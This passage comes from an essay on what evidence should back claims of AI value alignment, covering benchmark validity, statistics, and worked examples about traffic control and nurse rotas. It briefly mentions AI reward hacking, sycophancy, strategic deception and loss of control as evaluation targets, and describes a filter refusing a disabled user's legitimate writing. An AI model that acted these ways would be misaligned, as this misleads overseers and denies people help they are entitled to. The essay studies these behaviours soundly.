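| Stray and colleagues | Political hostility, down 0.027 standard deviations | The researchers', on society's behalf | Yes, 9,386 | 1, part of 3 |

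These papers illustrate different meanings of alignment and are not a random sample, so the proportions in the table can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field. The last column also involves judgement, and another reader might give some papers slightly more or less credit.

The papers that get furthest don't have the most impressive numbers. A score near 100 per cent is much easier to get when nobody outside the research team can disagree with the answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote their own correct answers, whereas Blair and colleagues had to predict the answers of real people.

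Evidence can also leave a step in the argument unsupported. Stray and colleagues' experiment on real feeds is the best evidence in the table of an effect outside the laboratory, but it did not show that users wanted their feeds ranked that way. No paper in the table establishes the final step, and an experiment alone could not do so.

### When efficiency is an ethical good

Efficiency, revenue and capability can all matter ethically. Someone who gets home 20 minutes earlier can spend that time with her children. Burning less fuel means cleaner air. A robot that needs five corrections instead of 500 is less of a burden to its owner and has fewer chances to break something or hurt someone. Revenue may pay for a service that users get free, and a more capable medical assistant should make fewer dangerous mistakes. Researchers who say which of these benefits their work provides, and to whom,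 are making an ethical claim that evidence could support.

The defence is weaker when the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose a new traffic controller saves 90 drivers 20 seconds each and makes ten pedestrians wait an extra 60 seconds each. The drivers save 1,800 seconds in total and the pedestrians lose 600, so the average person saves 12 seconds. Whoever chooses the measure strongly influences this result. If the city counts only vehicles, it will report an average saving of 20 seconds and omit the pedestrians' loss.

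The gain may also disappear when the mix of drivers and pedestrians changes. Outside a school, the same controller might serve 70 drivers and 30 pedestrians. The drivers would save 1,400 seconds in total, the pedestrians would lose 1,800, and the average person would wait four seconds longer. Even at the original junction, the gain vanishes if a second spent waiting in the rain counts three times as much as a second spent sitting in a warm car. Treating everybody's seconds as equal is a respectable ethical position, but it needs a defence, as any other would. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers routinely averaged accuracy with equal weight for every case, without discussing the choice.

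Claims about saving energy need a similar check, because a more efficient system may simply do more work. If a company halves the energy needed for each answer and people then ask three times as many questions, total energy use rises by half. Birhane and colleagues found that papers commonly valued efficiency as a way to scale up. Only 15 per cent of the papers that promoted efficiency valued needing few resources, and none presented evidence that efficiency had reduced hardware use or carbon emissions. The extra answers may still be worth the energy, but they are a different benefit from saving energy.

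Revenue does worse than time or energy on these questions, because the company chooses the measure and advertisers' payments decide the result. In the earlier example, the noodle shop's ad ranked below the games company's. If the shop had paid £5 per sale instead of £2, its ad would have ranked first without any change in what the user wanted.

A more capable model may benefit some people and endanger others. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 by ordinary standards but could be judged worse on safety, since it might help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Ren and colleagues found that models' capability correlated strongly with their knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, at 0.81 to 0.88. The knowledge that makes a model a better chemistry tutor can also make it more useful to a poisoner, and both count as improvement in a capability score.

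## What evidence a claim of value alignment should require

When a score can rise for good or bad reasons, researchers have to show what the rise means. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to broad claims, such as that a model can reason in general, based only on a narrow test such as a set of exam questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on their paper, reduces the problem to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence connects the two? *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces this approach to work on educational testing from the 1990s and 2000s.

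### What benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well research on language models addresses such questions. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, then used a language model to discard unsuitable ones. Experts, 29 in all, read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark. About 8 per cent of these benchmarks tested alignment.

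Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the papers they reviewed defined what they measured, whereas Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of alignment papers don't say what they mean by values. The two results are compatible because Bean and colleagues counted a definition of anything a paper measured, including code generation. They judged 47.8 per cent of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often aimed to measure things with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

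The review recorded how researchers chose their test questions, but not how many justified the choice. It found that 17.1 per cent used random sampling for at least part of the test, while 27 per cent relied partly on whatever data was at hand. Convenient data can mislead. For example, examiners who ban calculators in a mathematics exam pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. Moral dilemmas from an advice forum might have a similar fault, because people post the conflicts they find hard rather than the ordinary ones.

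Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one assistant respects privacy in 78 of 100 scenarios and another respects it in 70 of a different 100. The gap of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12, so the first assistant may be no better. With 1,000 scenarios each, the margin would be about 4 and the same gap would be convincing.

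Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review did not cover robots, advertising, or benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. The right-hand column applies it to an invented test of whether an assistant respects privacy.

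| Recommendation | What it would mean for a privacy test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what counts as a breach |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that models don't fail because of the answer format |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from a stated range of cases, such as medical, family and work secrets |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what an older privacy test left out |
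| Prepare for contamination | Keep some cases secret, in case models have trained on the rest |
| Compare models statistically | Give margins of error and describe any human raters |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether models breached privacy or misread the question |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why success on these cases matters outside the test |

Contamination, in which test questions leak into training data, can be a serious problem. When researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, models' scores fell significantly, probably because the models had seen the originals in training. Moral dilemmas can leak in the same way.

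A team could follow most of this list and still miss what people care about, because the list doesn't require researchers to ask them. For example, the team might define a breach of privacy as revealing someone's name, write a thousand representative cases and report a precise score, even though the people concerned worry much more about their medical records.

### From an idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe how other people could help to write the definition. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

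1. The background concept is everything people mean by a term.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which says what to observe and how to combine the observations.
3. The instrument is the practical means of measuring, such as instructions for annotators or a scoring program.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To get a definition, researchers might choose certain groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and list patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The instrument could be a team of annotators with written guidelines. If they find two animal comparisons and one disease comparison in a chatbot's answer, the answer scores 3.

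The framework separates arguments about the definition from arguments about how it is measured. Few people outside machine learning can inspect a scoring program, but a disabled person can read the definition's list of patterns and point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Once the definition is settled, specialists can check whether the annotators and the program follow it.

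Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument for measuring it. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed.

A more extreme example from alignment research is a prompt, reprinted in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), that tells a language model to rate from 0 to 100 how well aligned another model's answer is "with human values". It doesn't define those values or name anyone who holds them, and it tells the judging model to return a number even if it is unsure. The prompt may work well enough to flag shocking answers for a person to read. But a rise in the average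 score from 71 to 78 would have no clear meaning, because nobody has said what the scale measures.

Wallach and colleagues recommend kinds of evidence that are mostly familiar from psychology, including convergent and discriminant validity. They also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of measuring. For example, if a company uses the score for demeaning text to block answers, it may refuse to help a disabled user write about the insults she has received. Using even an accurate score could therefore harm the people it was meant to protect.

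### Separating the target from other influences

Even with a good definition, a score can reflect something else. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for grading studies on this point. To earn the best grade, researchers have to distinguish the construct they are studying from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy. They also have to address more mundane explanations, such as that the model had memorised the answer or was following instructions.

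Tests of the same construct should also agree, but they don't always. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared how 33 alignment evaluations ranked several models. Two tests of sycophancy produced strongly correlated rankings, but two tests of reward hacking did not. A developer could therefore publish whichever reward hacking result looked better, and readers who saw only that result could not tell that the other test gave a worse one.

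Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate a model's abilities from its size and from the quirks of individual tests. In simplified form, the method assumes that

task score = loading × ability + error specific to the task

ability = weight × log(model size) + remainder

The loading is how strongly a task depends on the ability. Psychologists' factor models use only the first equation. This works for people, but larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so what looks like a general ability may be little more than size. The second equation allows size to influence an ability without being mistaken for it. The full method also relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because scores can't rise above 100 per cent or fall much below the rate for guessing.

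Kearns fitted the method to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, mostly tests of reasoning. An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which explained 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. In the new model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for size. But a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor.

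The method also predicted scores on an unseen task somewhat better than a rival did. Its average error was 1.16, compared with the rival's 1.47, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. The separation is a sensible idea, but these results don't yet show that it works reliably.

Kearns did not test any alignment benchmarks, although many of them track general capability and could use such a correction. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of capability goes with 10 extra points on an ethics test. Model A has a capability of 2 and scores 80, while model B has a capability of 0 and scores 65. Based on capability alone, we would expect a gap of 20 points, but the gap is only 15, so B does better for its capability than A does. A's developers can't attribute A's higher score to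 their ethical training until they have explained why.

The capability-adjusted score is also an imperfect measure of ethics. It contains all the test's random error, and if more capable models understand moral situations better, the adjustment removes some of what the test was meant to measure. Researchers should report both the raw and adjusted scores.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much evidence a paper needs depends on how much it claims. The four steps from a score to an ethical conclusion correspond to four claims:

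| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system optimises the stated objective | A benchmark result, with a fair comparison and a margin of error |
| It reflects these people's values | A definition, a named group, the group's participation, and convergent and discriminant tests |
| It will do so in use | A field trial and a later follow-up |
| It is ethically better | An argument about who is affected, what they gain and lose, and who may decide |

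Suppose a supplier sells shift-planning software to a hospital and says that it is aligned with the nurses' value of fairness. The software's objective is to reduce the gap in the number of night shifts between the nurses who work the most and those who work the fewest. In tests on old staffing data, the average gap falls from four nights a month to one. This supports the claim that the software optimises its objective.

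The nurses' idea of fairness may differ from the software's formula. One rota might give four nurses five nights each, while another gives two of them four nights and the other two six, because those two asked for extra nights. The software rates the first rota higher, but all four nurses might prefer the second. The supplier therefore needs to ask the ward's nurses, including those who work part-time, what they count as fair before choosing a formula.

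The paper can then test the formula. A test of convergent validity could show nurses pairs of rotas and check whether the score favours the ones they call fairer. A test of discriminant validity has to rule out that nurses call a rota fair because it gives them fewer night shifts, for example by asking them to judge rotas from another ward, where they have nothing to gain.

Success in these tests would not guarantee success on the ward. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two clinics that use the same language model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other requires the model to collect the patient's history, medication and allergies first. The second system will detect missing information that the first misses, but no test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems.

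The team also tested four such set-ups with three models. Two trained coders read 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced each one, and scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user check it. A prompt that asked for this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. A developer who swaps one model for another therefore can't assume that the same safeguard still works. None of the 16 benchmarks in the team's extended audit measured this kind of help.

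A field trial of the rota software would compare wards that use it with similar wards that don't, and check them again after several months. By then nurses may have swapped shifts, or managers may have overridden the software whenever someone was ill. The hospital's existing records would help, but according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), accurate data collected for one purpose can fail as evidence for another. Complaints about rotas might fall because the rotas are fairer, or because the new software has no way to submit them.

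The ethical claim also concerns people who were not part of the trial. A rota that every nurse considers fair could leave the least experienced staff together on Sunday nights, which would put patients at risk. A study can estimate how often this happens and how many more errors result, but the hospital has to justify the extra risk, and it should consult both patients and nurses before deciding whether to use the rota.

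### The strongest claim for the traffic light

Korecki and colleagues conclude that their voting traffic light aligns well with both of the preferences in its population of drivers. They add that the social effects of using such a system are likely to be positive, although a simulation can't quantify them. The evidence supports something narrower:

In a simulation of one junction, a controller that weighted two objectives by drivers' votes avoided the extreme behaviour of controllers trained on either objective alone. When half the drivers wanted fewer stops and half wanted shorter waits, it matched the better of two simpler controllers on both measures in heavy traffic. In light traffic, one of the simpler controllers did better on both.

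This is a useful engineering result, and "preference-weighted traffic control" would describe it accurately. The result contains no claim about values because the drivers were simulated. The researchers also assumed that drivers vote honestly, trust the voting rule and vote for what they want for everyone at the junction. A real driver who is late for work may do none of these.

The researchers could strengthen the claim a little in simulation by testing other splits of preferences, as they suggest. If 90 per cent of drivers wanted shorter waits, the controller should switch the light more often than if 10 per cent did. If its behaviour hardly changed, it would be a good compromise between two objectives but would not be responding much to voters.

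A claim that the traffic controller reflects people's values would require asking drivers, pedestrians and nearby residents what they want from a junction, then checking whether stops and waits capture it. A claim that it will reflect those values in use would require running it at real junctions for several months. No trial could settle whether only people in cars should vote, so the city would still have to decide that.

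### Where to state the limits of a claim

Bean and colleagues suggest that researchers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skipped. Vishwarupe and colleagues want papers to replace a single alignment score with a profile that lists separate results for the model, its conversations with users and different set-ups, and states which uses of the system the evidence covers. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (2024) recommends the four levels from background concept to score as a common format.

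*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation and sorted them into five groups, from design to publication. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, recently urged evaluators to acknowledge the limits of measurement. Authors are free to ignore all of these recommendations.

Kearns quotes a provision of the European Union's AI Act that classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. Technical experts have to work out which tools are appropriate. The provision concerns what a model can do rather than whose values it serves, so a developer could satisfy it without any evidence of value alignment.

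### Is the standard too expensive?

Stricter standards take time and money. Wallach and colleagues reply that researchers who already think about their assumptions only need to write them down. Researchers don't have to consult social scientists or the people affected, but doing so is wise when much depends on the result. A film recommender doesn't need the same evidence as software that allocates hospital care.

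Some of this evidence is cheaper to gather than it sounds. Based on the fees they report, Hegemann and colleagues paid about £2,400 in total to the people who completed the three surveys behind their scale of perceived alignment. The researchers' own time must have cost far more, but other teams can now reuse the scale if they check that it suits their setting.

Field trials are harder to require, because a university team can't easily test a new ranking method on a whole social network or take over a city's traffic lights, while the companies and agencies that run them can. A strict standard would let the owners of large systems make stronger claims than their critics. The best remedy for this disadvantage is to give outside researchers access, because lowering the standard would only let both sides claim things they haven't shown.

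### Would early research stall?

The standard applies only to papers that claim value alignment. New methods usually begin in simple simulations, which could not be published if every paper had to include a field trial. A team can still publish such work under a narrower label. A program that learns which of two answers raters will pick does "preference matching", a robot that works out which dish someone is cooking does "goal inference", and an advertising system that favours lucrative ads does "revenue ranking".

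Researchers can still use the phrase "value alignment" in a paper's introduction to describe their aim, and use a narrower label for the result. People who search for the phrase will then still find the paper. Similarly, medical researchers who hope to cure cancer report that a compound shrank tumours in mice without claiming to have found a cure.

A narrower label such as "preference matching" is still vague without details of whose preferences were matched, on what kinds of choices and how often.

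### Can anyone measure values?

Some scholars doubt that values can be turned into numbers. Smart and colleagues describe pluralists, who hold that love, knowledge and justice are each good in themselves and can't all be placed on one scale. They also discuss "thick" accounts of values, which depend on the details of a culture and a situation. A word like "respectful" may lose much of its meaning when a researcher reduces it to a list of behaviours.

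Wallach and colleagues point out that social scientists have measured abstract and disputed concepts such as ideology and democracy for more than fifty years. They have never agreed on a perfect measure of democracy, but an index that records whether governments hold elections and jail journalists is still informative. Researchers can treat alignment the same way, by measuring particular commitments separately and saying what each measure leaves out. This approach answers the pluralists fairly well because it doesn't require a single scale. It only partly answers the defenders of thick values, and interviews may suit their concerns better than scores.

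Arvan, whom Smart and colleagues cite, makes the more radical argument that reliable alignment is impossible. He reasons that any set of observations of a language model is finite, and that infinitely many misaligned patterns of behaviour would fit it as well as the aligned one, so the model is far more likely to turn out misaligned later.

Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of test results, whether the thing tested is a language model or a bridge. Even if a bridge has stood for a century, its record fits patterns in which it collapses tomorrow. But concluding that collapse is likely would require treating every pattern as equally probable, and engineers have good reasons not to. Researchers understand language models much less well than bridges, so they have weaker reasons for confidence. They should therefore limit their claims to conditions like those they tested, and keep checking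 after release.

If the sceptics are right that values can't be measured, that doesn't justify weak measurements. Researchers could still describe what a system did and let the people it affected judge it, but they couldn't also report a numerical increase in its value alignment, such as 12 per cent.
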